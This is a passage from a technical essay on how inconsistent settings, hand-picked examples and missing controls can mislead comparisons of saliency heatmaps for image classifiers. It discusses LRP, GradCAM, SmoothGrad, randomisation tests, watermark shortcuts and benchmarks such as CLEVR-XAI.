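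The researcher may well be right that her network behaves differently at the two hospitals, but her maps are not evidence of it.

### Settings that can vary unnoticed

A figure can easily end up with two baselines by accident, because software fills in many settings by default and the same default can have different effects on different data.

| Setting | How it can vary without anyone noticing |
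|---|---|
| Predicted or true class | The software explains the true class where labels exist and the predicted class elsewhere |
| Logit or probability | One version of the network includes the softmax step and another leaves it out |
| Baseline | Zero means black in raw pixels, but the average colour once the software has subtracted that colour |
| Patches | A square of 16 by 16 pixels covers more of a small picture than of a large one |
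| LRP rule | The software assigns rules by type of layer, and two networks have different layers |
| Number of samples | Someone reduces it for the larger data set to save time |
| Signed or absolute values | Habits differ between data sets |
| Colour scale | The software stretches each map to its own maximum |

### Which class does the map explain?

The predicted class and the true class are the same whenever the network is right, so mixing them up affects only the heatmaps for misclassified images. If a network calls a cat a dog, a map for the predicted class shows the evidence for "dog", and a map for the true class shows the evidence for "cat". A study can use either class, as long as it uses the same one throughout. A study that switches between them could conclude that the network uses different parts of the image when it makes mistakes, simply because the maps for those images explain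 a different class.

*CASE* suggests that readers often could not spot the switch by looking at the maps. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer tested GradCAM and four related class-activation methods, all of which combine the feature maps of one chosen layer. They compared each method's maps for a picture's two most likely classes. A method passed on a network if the median overlap of the top 5% of pixels was significantly below 50%. On ImageNet, the five methods failed 10 of the 20 tests. GradCAM passed on DenseNet-201 but failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large.

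The test was easy to pass, since two unrelated maps would share about 5% of their top pixels. Still, a failure doesn't show that the maps are wrong. The two most likely classes are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, and the network may use the same fur as evidence for both.

The DenseNet result also depends on a setting missing from the table above, the layer that supplies the feature maps. Williamson and his co-authors had used the network's last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. When they switched to the last normalisation layer, where nearly all channels were active, all five methods except ScoreCAM failed. Retraining the network with five random seeds on another data set, CIFAR-100, made no such difference. A figure labelled "GradCAM on DenseNet" can therefore show maps that distinguish between classes or maps that don't, depending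 on the layer used, which the caption may not mention.

Their own method, also called CASE, takes a class's gradient and removes the part it shares with the classes the network most often confuses with that class. If the gradient for "tiger shark" were (1, 1, -1) and the average gradient for the confusable classes were (1, 0, 0), the remainder would be (0, 1, -1). The method passed on all four networks. But its maps show what distinguishes a class from those classes, which can differ from what supports the class, so a figure that mixes them with GradCAM maps would also be uneven. On VGG-19, covering CASE's top pixels lowered the network's confidence by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.15 for LayerCAM, one of the five older methods.

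### Sample sizes and smoothing

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) show in *SAM* how much a single setting can matter. They used four methods to explain why a ResNet-50 had classified one photograph as "matchstick". For each method, they changed one common setting and left the rest at their defaults. The setting was the random seed for LIME, and the size of the covering patch, the radius of a blur or the number of samples for the other three. All 12 maps were different.

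Bansal and colleagues found that individual heatmaps were sensitive to settings, but this did not show up in the usual accuracy scores, averaged over their 1,735 pictures, presumably because gains on some pictures offset losses on others. A researcher who judges a setting by such an average could conclude that it hardly matters, even though the maps that readers see change considerably.

Uneven settings can also hide a difference between networks. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to ignore tiny adversarial changes. The plain gradient maps of the two networks had an average structural similarity of 0.239. Applying Guided Backprop to the ordinary network alone raised this to 0.377. Applying SmoothGrad to the ordinary network alone had a similar effect, which grew with the number of noisy copies averaged.

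Bansal and colleagues consider this misleading because the maps look alike even though the classifiers are quite different. But both networks recognise the same objects, so the noise may have been hiding a real similarity. The experiment cannot settle this, because nobody knows how similar correct maps of the two networks would be. It does show that smoothing only one network's maps changes how similar the networks appear.

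Using the same number of samples everywhere doesn't quite solve the problem. In one example, the SmoothGrad map changed over five times as much between 50 and 800 samples for the ordinary network as for the other network. Comparing the two at 50 samples would therefore mean comparing a rough estimate with a nearly final one. It would be fairer to keep sampling until each map's estimated error falls below the same limit.

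### Signs and colours

Processing a heatmap after attribution can change what it shows. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, describe the practice of showing signed gradients for MNIST digits but absolute values for ImageNet photographs, apparently because each looks clearer that way. Anyone who compares published maps for the two datasets is therefore comparing different quantities. For the toy picture, the signed gradient is (1, 1, -1) and the absolute version is (1, 1, 1), which hides that the third patch counts against the class.

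The sign also matters for tests. Llorente and colleagues blacked out pixels in order of importance and recorded how often a ResNet-18 kept its original prediction on CIFAR-10. The area under the resulting curve was 0.23 when they ranked pixels by absolute gradient and 0.11 when they used only positive gradients, which means predictions changed much sooner with positive gradients. Ranking by absolute value also did worse on the toy classifier with black filling.

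Software must also reduce each colour pixel's three numbers to one. Gradient maps conventionally use the largest absolute value. If a pixel's three gradients are 0.9, -0.8 and -0.1, this convention gives 0.9, while their mean is 0.

Treating every map alike can also discard information. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark on convolutional networks and vision transformers, takes the absolute value of every map and then rescales it so that its lowest number becomes 0 and its highest 1. This is reasonable because class-activation maps have no negative values and the methods use very different scales. But for the toy picture, the Shapley map with a black baseline becomes (1, 0.14, 0), and the LRP-alpha-beta map changes from (2.67, 1.33, -2) to (1, 0, 0.5). Although the original maps ranked the patches in the same order, the processed maps rank them differently, and the LRP-alpha-beta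 map now gives more weight to a patch that lowered the score than to one that raised it.

The last step is colouring, where scaling each map to its own maximum can hide differences in the size of the values. Suppose a second toy picture is ten times darker, at (0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Its score is 0.2 instead of 2, and its Shapley values with a black baseline are also a tenth of the original's. Dividing each map by its own maximum turns both into (1, 0.45, -0.36), so a reader would see two identical heatmaps.

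Stretching can also make equal contributions look different. Suppose the lungs contribute 1 to the score in each of two X-rays, and the second X-ray also has a metal marker that contributes 10. The lungs then appear in full red in the first map but at a tenth of that intensity in the second.

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) remedies this by using one maximum for the whole set of maps. This works less well if a few values are extreme, a problem that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes for scaling by the maximum in general. If one pixel in the set had a value of 50, the toy map's 1.83 would be almost invisible. Using the 99th percentile of the whole set avoids this, but it shows the top 1% of values in the same shade.

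A common scale is only right for questions about amounts. For questions about the share of the score each region supplied, the right method is to divide each map by its picture's score, and the two toy maps then really are the same. The choice of target score also affects how strong a map looks. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p × (1 - p) times the gradient of the logit lead. That factor is 0.24 at a probability of 0.6 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A gradient map of the probability can therefore be 24 times fainter for the more confident prediction, even if the logit lead responds to the pixels in exactly the same way.

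### Pictures chosen by hand

Even when researchers apply settings evenly, they must still choose which images to show in the figure. Nauta and colleagues found that 33% of the papers in their review supported their explanations only with anecdotal evidence, although this share was falling. Llorente and colleagues note that papers commonly show a few examples, and that none of the papers they cite for this practice explain how the examples were selected. Leavitt and Morcos warn that visual inspection can lead to cherry-picking, whether intentional or not.

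Even a little selection of examples can mislead readers. Suppose a method's heatmaps look right on only 30% of images, and a researcher looks through 20 images for four good examples. She has a 0.89 chance of finding at least four. She would almost certainly find them with a method that looks right on 90% of images too, so a figure showing four good examples hardly helps readers tell the two methods apart.

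If she had drawn four images at random and shown their maps regardless of how they looked, all four maps would look right with probability 0.008 under the poor method and 0.66 under the good one, a ratio of about 81. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how she chose the images, which a reader cannot see.

Claims about differences are even easier to support in this way. Suppose the ears are the most highlighted part in half of all cat pictures and half of all dog pictures, so there is no difference between the two. With 20 pictures of each, a researcher would have a more than 99% chance of finding four cat pictures in which the ears are highlighted most and four dog pictures in which they are not.

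Llorente and colleagues avoid this by drawing their examples at random, but only from correctly classified pictures. This rule is reasonable if a study states it and limits its conclusion to such pictures, since the heatmaps for misclassified ones may look quite different. The rule can also favour one side of a comparison. *CASE* kept, for each network, the pictures that network classified correctly, so the pictures may have differed between its four networks. Bansal and colleagues used only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, which makes their comparison cleaner but leaves out more of the hard cases.

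### Sorting all the heatmaps

A random sample can easily miss a strategy that the network uses on one picture in fifty. Averaging the heatmaps of a whole class doesn't reveal it either. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), the average heatmap for ships highlights little more than the centre of the picture, while individual maps highlight a wheelhouse, sails or a bow.

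They propose sorting the maps into groups instead, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. The software first makes an LRP heatmap for every picture of interest and shrinks all the maps to the same small size. It then links the maps, giving more similar maps stronger links, and computes numbers called eigenvalues from these links. If the maps form k completely separate groups, exactly k eigenvalues are zero, so a large jump after the k smallest ones suggests k groups. For example, with two groups of three identical maps and links of strength 1 within each group only, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. A person then looks at each group and works out what its maps have in common.

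Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. A deep network's heatmaps for "aeroplane" fell into clearly separate groups, one of which highlighted the borders of the picture. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software had padded the photographs at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. When the researchers padded the pictures in another way, the network's output changed strongly. They had previously inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

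This is good evidence that sorting heatmaps into groups can find what browsing misses, especially because changing the pictures confirmed the result. Sorting also helps authors choose examples better, since they can show some from each group and state how large the group is.

However, the groups don't always match the classifier's strategies. Another classifier's maps for the horse pictures formed four groups, two of which showed the same strategy of relying on a source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The procedure separated them because it compares maps by position. For the same reason, it could merge two different strategies that both involve the middle of the frame. Shrinking the maps also removes fine detail, and a strategy that appears in only a few pictures may not form a group.

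Sorting heatmaps into groups also depends on using the same settings for every map. If half the heatmaps for a set of identical toy pictures used a baseline of 0 and the other half used a baseline of 1, the software would find two perfectly separate groups. A researcher could easily mistake these for two different strategies used by the network.

### Should the settings fit the image?

Identical settings may themselves be unfair because images differ. For example, an occlusion patch that covers a ship may cover only a tiny part of a forest. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) tested five attribution methods on three collections of aerial and satellite pictures. They found that occlusion and LIME depend heavily on the baseline and the layout of the scene, and they offer guidelines for choosing settings for such pictures.

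The objection is right that settings can reasonably vary, but how they are chosen matters. A rule fixed in advance, such as "fill each gap with the picture's own average colour", treats all pictures alike even though the fillings differ, because anyone could apply it without seeing a heatmap. Choosing the filling after looking at the maps lets the researcher favour those that look right. Suppose each setting has a 30% chance of producing such a map, independently of the others. Someone who tries five settings per picture and keeps the best map will get a good-looking one for 83% of pictures. Real settings are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but the maps would still reflect the researcher's expectations as well as the classifier. Wickstrøm and colleagues used the same kind of freedom to decide which method won a pixel-flipping test.

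Researchers can also choose an interpretation after seeing the heatmap. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a study of heatmaps for game-playing agents, cites a published claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. It is hard to think of a heatmap that would have counted against this claim.

A rule fixed in advance prevents such picking, but it can still create differences. Suppose the rule sets each toy picture's baseline to the brightness of its darkest patch. For (2, 1, 1), the baseline is 1 and the Shapley map is (1, 0, 0). For (2, 1, 0), the baseline is 0 and the map is (2, 1, 0). The second patch has the same brightness in both pictures but gets 0 in the first map and 1 in the second. With a baseline of 0 for both pictures, it would get 0.83 and 1, so most of the difference comes from the rule. A study that adapts its settings should therefore repeat the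 comparison with one common setting and report whether the difference remains.

### What a report must state

Readers can check this only if researchers publish their choices. The most detailed list of what to report comes from pathology, where networks diagnose disease from very large scans of tissue. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 100 studies and gives reporting recommendations for each method.

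| Method | What to report |
|---|---|
| LRP | Propagation rules, their parameters and any normalisation |
| Integrated Gradients | Baseline and number of steps along the line |
| SHAP | Background data that stand in for missing features, and how the software samples |
| GradCAM | The layer |
| SmoothGrad | Amount of noise and number of noisy copies |
| LIME | Division into superpixels, sampling, and how quickly an altered picture loses weight as it departs from the original |
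| RISE | Number, size and spacing of the masks |

For LIME, Innani and colleagues also want authors to repeat the run and report how well the rankings agree. For FullGrad, a gradient method, they want authors to report whether they took absolute values after the calculation, how they combined the colour channels and how they normalised the map. Authors should report these steps for other methods too, since they can change any heatmap.

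They also recommend showing at least one gradient-based and one removal-based method together and describing where the two disagree. Methods this different are less likely to make the same errors.

These items mostly concern how the maps were made. A paper that compares groups of pictures should also report the exact target score, the rule for choosing the class, the colour scale, the number of pictures examined and the rule for choosing those in the figure. If any setting varied between pictures, the authors should give the rule and say whether they fixed it before seeing the maps. For the two hospitals, a short note covers most of this: the maps explain the pneumonia logit of all 400 X-rays, with one baseline and one colour scale throughout, and the figure shows four X-rays per hospital, drawn at random before anyone had computed a map.

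## Controls that separate the model from the picture

A heatmap may highlight part of a picture because the classifier relies on that part, or only because the part is bright or has sharp edges. A well-known LRP result shows how to tell the two apart. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007 carry a photographer's watermark, usually near the bottom left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues made LRP heatmaps for a classifier that recognised horses well, and the maps highlighted the watermark more than the horse.

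A heatmap method that highlights any crisp lettering would have produced the same map, so the researchers also changed the pictures. When they removed the watermark from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised a horse. They then placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the classifier correctly found no horse. When they added the watermark to this picture, the classifier detected a horse.

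This evidence does not depend on LRP, because anyone could repeat the swap without making a heatmap. The heatmap was useful for choosing what to swap, since researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the watermark.

The published examples of the swap are single pictures, with no figures for how far the scores moved. A meadow is also a typical background for a horse, so the background may already have favored "horse", with the mark adding just enough to change the result. Pasting in other lettering of the same size and brightness would have shown whether the classifier responds to this mark or to any text in that corner.

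The classifier that relied on the watermark was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises edge patterns in several areas of the picture. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the mark from a horse photograph, a deep neural network's prediction and heatmap did not change noticeably. The two classifiers found horses almost equally well, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

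### Would the watermark have lit up anyway?

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a highlighted watermark is evidence that a network relies on it. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, a translucent white logo appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a clue to the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no logo.

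They trained small convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUROC in percent, which is the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture.

| Mark in training | Tested with mark mostly on dogs | Tested with mark on half of each | Tested without mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
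| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row lost 13 points when the mark stopped indicating the class, so they had relied on it. Those in the second row did about equally well on all three versions. If heatmaps show what a network relies on, the mark should be much more prominent in the first group's heatmaps.

To check this, Clark and colleagues made heatmaps of every test picture, with and without the mark, using deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, LRP-epsilon and LRP-alpha-beta. They took absolute values, averaged over the colour channels, and divided the average importance of the mark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. The mark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, so a ratio of 2 means that 12% of the picture receives about 24% of the importance.

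The table gives the mean ratios for cat pictures with the mark. The ratios for dog pictures were slightly lower. The last row is a simple edge filter, which does not use a network, so its value is the same in each column.

| Method | Trained with mark mostly on dogs | Trained with mark on half of each | Trained without mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
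| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-epsilon | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-alpha-beta | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The ratio was roughly 2 in every training condition, but ranged from 1.2 to 3.2 when dog pictures were included. Without the mark, the ratio for the same area was between 0.97 and 1.24. Across all three conditions, the presence of the mark explained 45% (deconvolution) to 67% (LRP-epsilon) of the variation in the ratio. Whether the mark had been a clue to the class or balanced in training explained only 2 to 3%.

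All five methods gave the mark slightly more importance when it had been a clue in training, and with well over a thousand test pictures this difference was far too consistent to be chance. For LRP-alpha-beta, adding the mark to a cat picture raised the ratio by 1.10 for the networks that relied on it and by 0.79 for the balanced ones. A researcher could use that difference if she had both kinds of network to compare, but with only one network she could not tell which kind it was from a map that highlights a watermark.

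### Reversing the brightness scale

Image files usually store black as 0 and white as the highest value. A method that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient may therefore favour bright regions because their values are large. To test this, Clark and colleagues reversed the scale, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and retrained the networks. The pictures showed the same content, and the networks were about as accurate as before.

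The methods now disagreed, and even the two LRP rules gave opposite results. Gradient SHAP and LRP-epsilon gave the marked area less importance than the same area without the mark, even for networks that relied on the mark. Integrated Gradients did the same, except for networks trained without the mark, where there was no clear change. Deconvolution and LRP-alpha-beta, like the edge filter, still gave the marked area more importance.

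The toy classifier, max(0, x1 + x2 - x3), shows how this can happen. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 3 and we store darkness instead, which is 3 minus brightness. The picture (2, 1, 1) becomes (1, 2, 2). To give the same scores, the classifier must compute max(0, 3 - d1 - d2 + d3), where d1, d2 and d3 are the darkness values. Gradient times input changes from (2, 1, -1) to (-1, -2, 2), so the first patch goes from the largest share to a negative one, although neither the picture nor its score has changed.

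The reversal changes the baseline from black to white, so the test doesn't prove that Gradient SHAP ignores the network. But it does undermine a common way of reading such maps. If a watermark's prominence depends on whether the baseline is black or white, prominence alone cannot show how much the network relies on the watermark.

A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of the whole picture instead of adding a logo. The AUROC of networks trained with lightness as a clue to the class fell from 96.8% to 64.3% once the clue became uninformative. Yet with every explanation method except deconvolution, brightening a picture raised the importance of its lightness values and darkening the picture lowered it, under every training condition. Deconvolution gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the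 networks that had learned to use lightness as a clue, which is how a useful method should behave.

### How far does the watermark result reach?

On the strictest reading, these experiments show that the methods mostly describe the picture and hardly reflect the network. Clark and colleagues come close to this view, but their use of absolute values allows another explanation. Suppose a watermark covers the second and third toy patches and brightens each by 1, so that (2, 1, 1) becomes (2, 2, 2). The score stays at 2 because the two changes cancel. The LRP-0 map goes from (2, 1, -1) to (2, 2, -2), and the signed total for the marked area is correctly zero both times. But the ratio that Clark and colleagues use rises from 0.75 to 1 because it ignores the signs.

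A balanced watermark could have the same effect in a real network, with many positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel. Adding up the signed contributions inside the mark would test this. Many published heatmaps show absolute values, so even if the contributions cancel, readers would still see a bright watermark and might draw the wrong conclusion.

Pixels that carry no information about the class can also be useful to a network. Suppose haze brightens the first and third toy patches equally, and only the first patch also shows the animal. The third patch then carries no information about the class, but subtracting it removes the haze from the first. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. The classifier uses it, so a faithful heatmap should give it some of the attribution. Clark and colleagues discuss this case and argue that a method that highlights suppressors is still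 a poor tool for finding shortcuts. That complaint is reasonable, but it differs from the claim that the heatmap misrepresents the score.

The results for networks trained without the mark fit this distinction. Their maps gave the mark the most importance, and their AUROC fell from 89.8% on clean pictures to 87.1% when half the pictures carried the mark. A faithful method might well highlight something that the network had never learned to ignore. AUROC doesn't show how much each picture's score changed, so a direct check would compare each picture's heatmap with the difference between its scores with and without the mark.

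Clark and colleagues left all settings at the software's defaults, so one could object that better settings might have worked. They reply that tuning a method until it highlights the right object requires knowing the right object, which nobody does in real applications. This argument is convincing against tuning on annotated pictures, but weaker against choosing LRP rules in advance for each type of layer, since that requires no annotations.

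The narrow range of methods and networks is a more serious limit. All five methods work backwards through the network, so the experiment provides little evidence about occlusion or Kernel SHAP, which measure changes in the score directly. The networks had only three convolutional layers, and the pictures in the watermark study were 128 by 128 pixels. The horse photograph is slight evidence against extending the result to every network, since the deep network's LRP map didn't change noticeably when the watermark disappeared. That is one picture judged by eye, but a method that always highlights crisp lettering should have produced a different map.

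The experiments give good reason to doubt that a highlighted watermark reveals a shortcut, at least for these backward-pass methods on small convolutional networks. They don't affect the original finding about the Fisher vector model, because the swap established it separately.

### Scrambling the network

Clark and colleagues had to train new networks with known behavior. An easier control keeps the picture the same and erases what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down, and making a new heatmap after each step. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot depend much on the weights they replaced. In a related check, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that labels such as "cat" and "dog" had no connection to the pictures, and compared its heatmaps with those of a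 properly trained network.

Randomising the model's weights clearly changed plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps. Guided Backprop maps barely changed when only the upper layers were randomised, although the network could no longer recognise anything. This result made the randomisation test influential, because Guided Backprop's crisp outlines had looked like good explanations.

The result can depend on how one compares the maps. If scrambling changes the toy weights from (1, 1, -1) to (1, -1, 1), the picture (2, 1, 1) still scores 2, but gradient times input changes from (2, 1, -1) to (2, -1, 1). The maps clearly differ, because two patches have switched signs. In absolute values, however, both maps are (2, 1, 1), which is just the brightness of the picture, so the method seems not to depend on the network.

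### Do some LRP rules ignore the later layers?

In 2020, Sixt and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation for such failures. They studied methods that modify the backward pass, including Deep Taylor decomposition and several LRP rules, and found that all of them except DeepLIFT produced heatmaps that were nearly independent of the weights in the later layers.

The reason is easiest to see for LRP-z+, which passes back only positive shares. For example, a network might have two neurons in each layer, with each neuron passing 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one. The relevance starts as (1, 0) if it is all at the "cat" neuron and (0, 1) if it is all at the "dog" neuron.

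| Layers passed | Start at "cat" | Start at "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two starts to a fifth of its previous size. After many layers, the map is almost the same wherever the relevance began, so scrambling the last layer barely changes it. Mathematically, the product of many matrices with positive entries approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. This fits Gibaru and Nyiri's measurements on VGG-16, where the steadier LRP rules ranked the pixels in almost the same order for the two most likely classes.

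Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passes 150% of its relevance to the neuron below it and -50% to the other, the difference doubles at every layer, and after three layers the two maps are (4.5, -3.5) and (-3.5, 4.5). The maps are easy to tell apart, but their values keep growing. The usual compromise is to use signed rules near the output and positive rules below. With three signed layers above three positive ones, the example ends at (0.532, 0.468) for "cat" and (0.468, 0.532) for "dog". With six positive layers, the two maps would be equal to four decimal places.

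Binder and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, replied in 2023 that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. They observed that some methods that score poorly on it do well on tests that measure changes in the classifier's output. One reason is that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. A channel that responds strongly to a picture sends large numbers upwards, so it will probably still have a large effect on the output when the weights above it are random. Even a correct heatmap should therefore keep some of its original shape.

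They also pointed out that a useless map can do very well, because the test scores maps by how much they change. A method that returns fresh random noise each time produces a completely different map after scrambling, which counts as a perfect result.

The reply shows that a map that changes more under randomisation is not necessarily better. The objection to maps that don't change at all, or that look nearly the same for "cat" and "dog", still stands. A randomisation check is therefore most useful for ruling out maps that stay the same. A partial change has no clear meaning unless we know how much a correct map should have changed.

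### Maps that never consult the classifier

Another control compares a heatmap with maps that cannot contain information about the classifier. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* for networks that detect AI-generated photographs in product reviews.

The first results from Kuturin and colleagues show why a control on the classifier itself has to come before any heatmap. One network separated real from generated photographs almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9999 out of 1. But the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers saved the generated ones as WebP too, the score fell to 0.7254, so the network had largely been recognising the file format. A heatmap would probably not have revealed this, because compression leaves traces all over a picture.

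They repaired the training data in two ways and used the two resulting detectors for the heatmap tests. For the first detector, they re-saved only the generated photographs as WebP. This detector gave generated files in their original format a median probability of 0.0004 of being fake. For the second, they gave both classes the same final encoding, which raised the average score on original files from 0.68 to 0.89. Even this detector changed its decision on a third of the pictures when the team saved each one in eight different ways.

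The team required every heatmap method to explain the detector's raw logit and counted any that could not as invalid. They then ran pixel flipping with blurred regions and recorded the average drop in the logit. They included three control maps: random noise, a blob in the centre of the picture, and the picture's edges. A method passed if the 95% interval for the picture-by-picture difference between its drop and the random map's lay entirely above zero.

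The random map was the baseline for the other 17 maps, which were 15 from real methods and the centre and edge controls. The table shows the advantage over the random map for six of the 17, with intervals in brackets. Attention rollout multiplies a transformer's attention weights through all its layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the output.

| Map | First detector, edited pictures | Second detector, edited pictures | Second detector, generated pictures |
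|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | -0.18 (-0.57 to 0.23) | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Attention rollout | 0.24 (-0.04 to 0.56) | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
| Integrated Gradients | -0.06 (-0.27 to 0.13) | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
| GradCAM++ | -0.16 (-0.54 to 0.12) | -0.002 (-0.027 to 0.036) | -0.016 (-0.038 to 0.007) |
| Centre | 0.03 (-0.50 to 0.55) | 0.037 (-0.055 to 0.098) | -0.058 (-0.120 to -0.002) |
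| Edges | 0.22 (-0.08 to 0.61) | 0.015 (-0.009 to 0.040) | -0.037 (-0.085 to 0.005) |

On the first detector, no map beat random on 100 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region. Two maps beat random on 60 fully generated photographs, but with 26 comparisons, chance alone could produce two such results. On the second detector, 12 of the 17 maps beat random on 200 edited photographs, and eight did on the generated ones. Neither the centre map nor the edge map beat random on either set, and the centre map did worse than random on the generated photographs.

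Kuturin and colleagues attribute the difference to the first detector's lack of response. It called 96 of the 100 edited photographs real, so its logit was low for almost any picture and there was little for a heatmap to explain. The wide intervals fit this explanation. The first detector's maps did not show an advantage, but the intervals are too wide to rule one out.

### Why resample by scene?

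The 95% intervals depend on the number of independent pictures. The full set has 368 edited photographs but only 217 scenes, because the team often made several edits of one background photograph, and in one case seven. Two edits of the same photograph are likely to give similar results, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated pictures.

Resampling by scene accounts for the similarity between results from edits of the same scene. The software first averages the results within each scene, so that a scene with seven edits counts only once. It then draws 217 scenes at random, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. After 2,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. If 200 pictures came from 50 scenes with four edits each, and all edits of a scene gave identical results, resampling single pictures would produce an interval only about half as wide as it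 should be.

In the runs that covered all 368 photographs, resampling by scene widened the intervals for locating the edits by 5% to 64%. It changed no rankings, and only one difference between a method and the centre map lost significance.

The result of 12 and eight maps comes from a smaller run that resampled single pictures, so its intervals for the edited photographs are probably too narrow. The conclusion still seems safe, because the weakest of the 12 maps had an advantage of 0.045 with a lower limit of 0.019, and widening its interval by 64% would leave the lower limit just above zero.

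### What beating a random map establishes

Attention rollout came third on both sets of photographs for the second detector, but it cannot show what the detector learned about fakes. Each detector adds a small final part to a general-purpose image network, and the team trained only the final part to recognise fakes. Attention rollout uses only the unchanged network, so it would give the same map if the team had trained the final part on shuffled labels. It would therefore necessarily fail the shuffled-label version of Adebayo and colleagues' check.

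Attention rollout can still find regions whose removal matters, because the detector's final part depends on the image network's output. Beating a random map therefore shows only that a map predicts the effect of blurring regions better than noise does. A separate control, such as the one with shuffled labels, is needed to show that the map reflects the detector's training.

The team also warn that they tested the second detector only with blur, the same way their occlusion method removes patches. On the first detector, replacing regions with the average colour instead switched the advantage of their three superpixel methods from negative to positive. None of these intervals excluded zero, and for one method the average of 2.36 came from a few extreme pictures, while the median was -0.08. The switch is a reason to repeat the test with another filling, but it doesn't establish that average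 colour favours these methods.

Controls matter just as much when testing whether a map finds the edited region. On the second detector, the best method had an average precision of 0.466 at picking out edited pixels, compared with 0.462 for the centre map and 0.170 for a random map. The comparison with the centre map shows that the method's score mostly reflects the tendency of people and editing tools to put things in the middle. In a separate run with the first detector, the same method scored 0.098 higher than the centre map on small edits and 0.160 lower on very large ones, which usually cover the centre.

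Occlusion reached only 0.256 on this measure, although it was among the best at finding regions that changed the logit. The two results are compatible, since a detector may rely on traces outside the edited object. The outlines of the edits are also imprecise. They mark the region the tool was asked to change, but for one of the three image generators, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside that region.

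### Pictures with a known answer

Computer-generated scenes avoid this imprecision, because the software that draws a scene records exactly which pixels belong to each object. In CLEVR-XAI, which Arras, Osman and Samek published in 2022, a network answers questions about scenes of simple shapes, such as "What colour is the small metal cube?" A good heatmap for the answer should highlight that cube. The benchmark measures the share of positive relevance that falls on the target object and how many of the highest-ranked pixels lie on it.

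One CLEVR-XAI scene can come with several questions, so the right region can change while every pixel stays the same. A cat or dog picture doesn't provide this control. If a scene has five equally prominent objects, an edge filter will put about a fifth of its total on each, whatever the question. A method that moves most of its relevance from the cube to the sphere when the question changes must be responding to more than the picture. CLEVR-XAI therefore directly tests the worry that Clark and colleagues raise about prominent objects.

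The benchmark still depends on the assumption that the network uses the target to answer. A correct answer makes this likely, but the scenes use only eight colours, so a random guess about colour is right one time in eight. The network may also need other objects, for example to tell that a cube is the small one. A heatmap that also highlights the larger cube would then lose points even if it were faithful, so the benchmark also supplies wider outlines that include other objects.

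A test of whether a map locates the target doesn't measure how the map divides the score within the target, or what it shows as evidence against the answer. If the first two toy patches are the target, all five LRP rules get a perfect result because they put all their positive relevance there, even though they give different results for the third patch.

Results from rendered shapes may also not hold for real photographs. The rendered objects are sharp and stand on a plain background, and the networks differ from those that classify X-rays. Clark and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the informative parts blend in with their surroundings, so that a method cannot succeed by highlighting whatever is conspicuous. A more direct test for the pneumonia classifier is to paste the metal marker onto X-rays that lack it, paste a different object of the same size and brightness onto copies of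 the same X-rays, and compare the scores.
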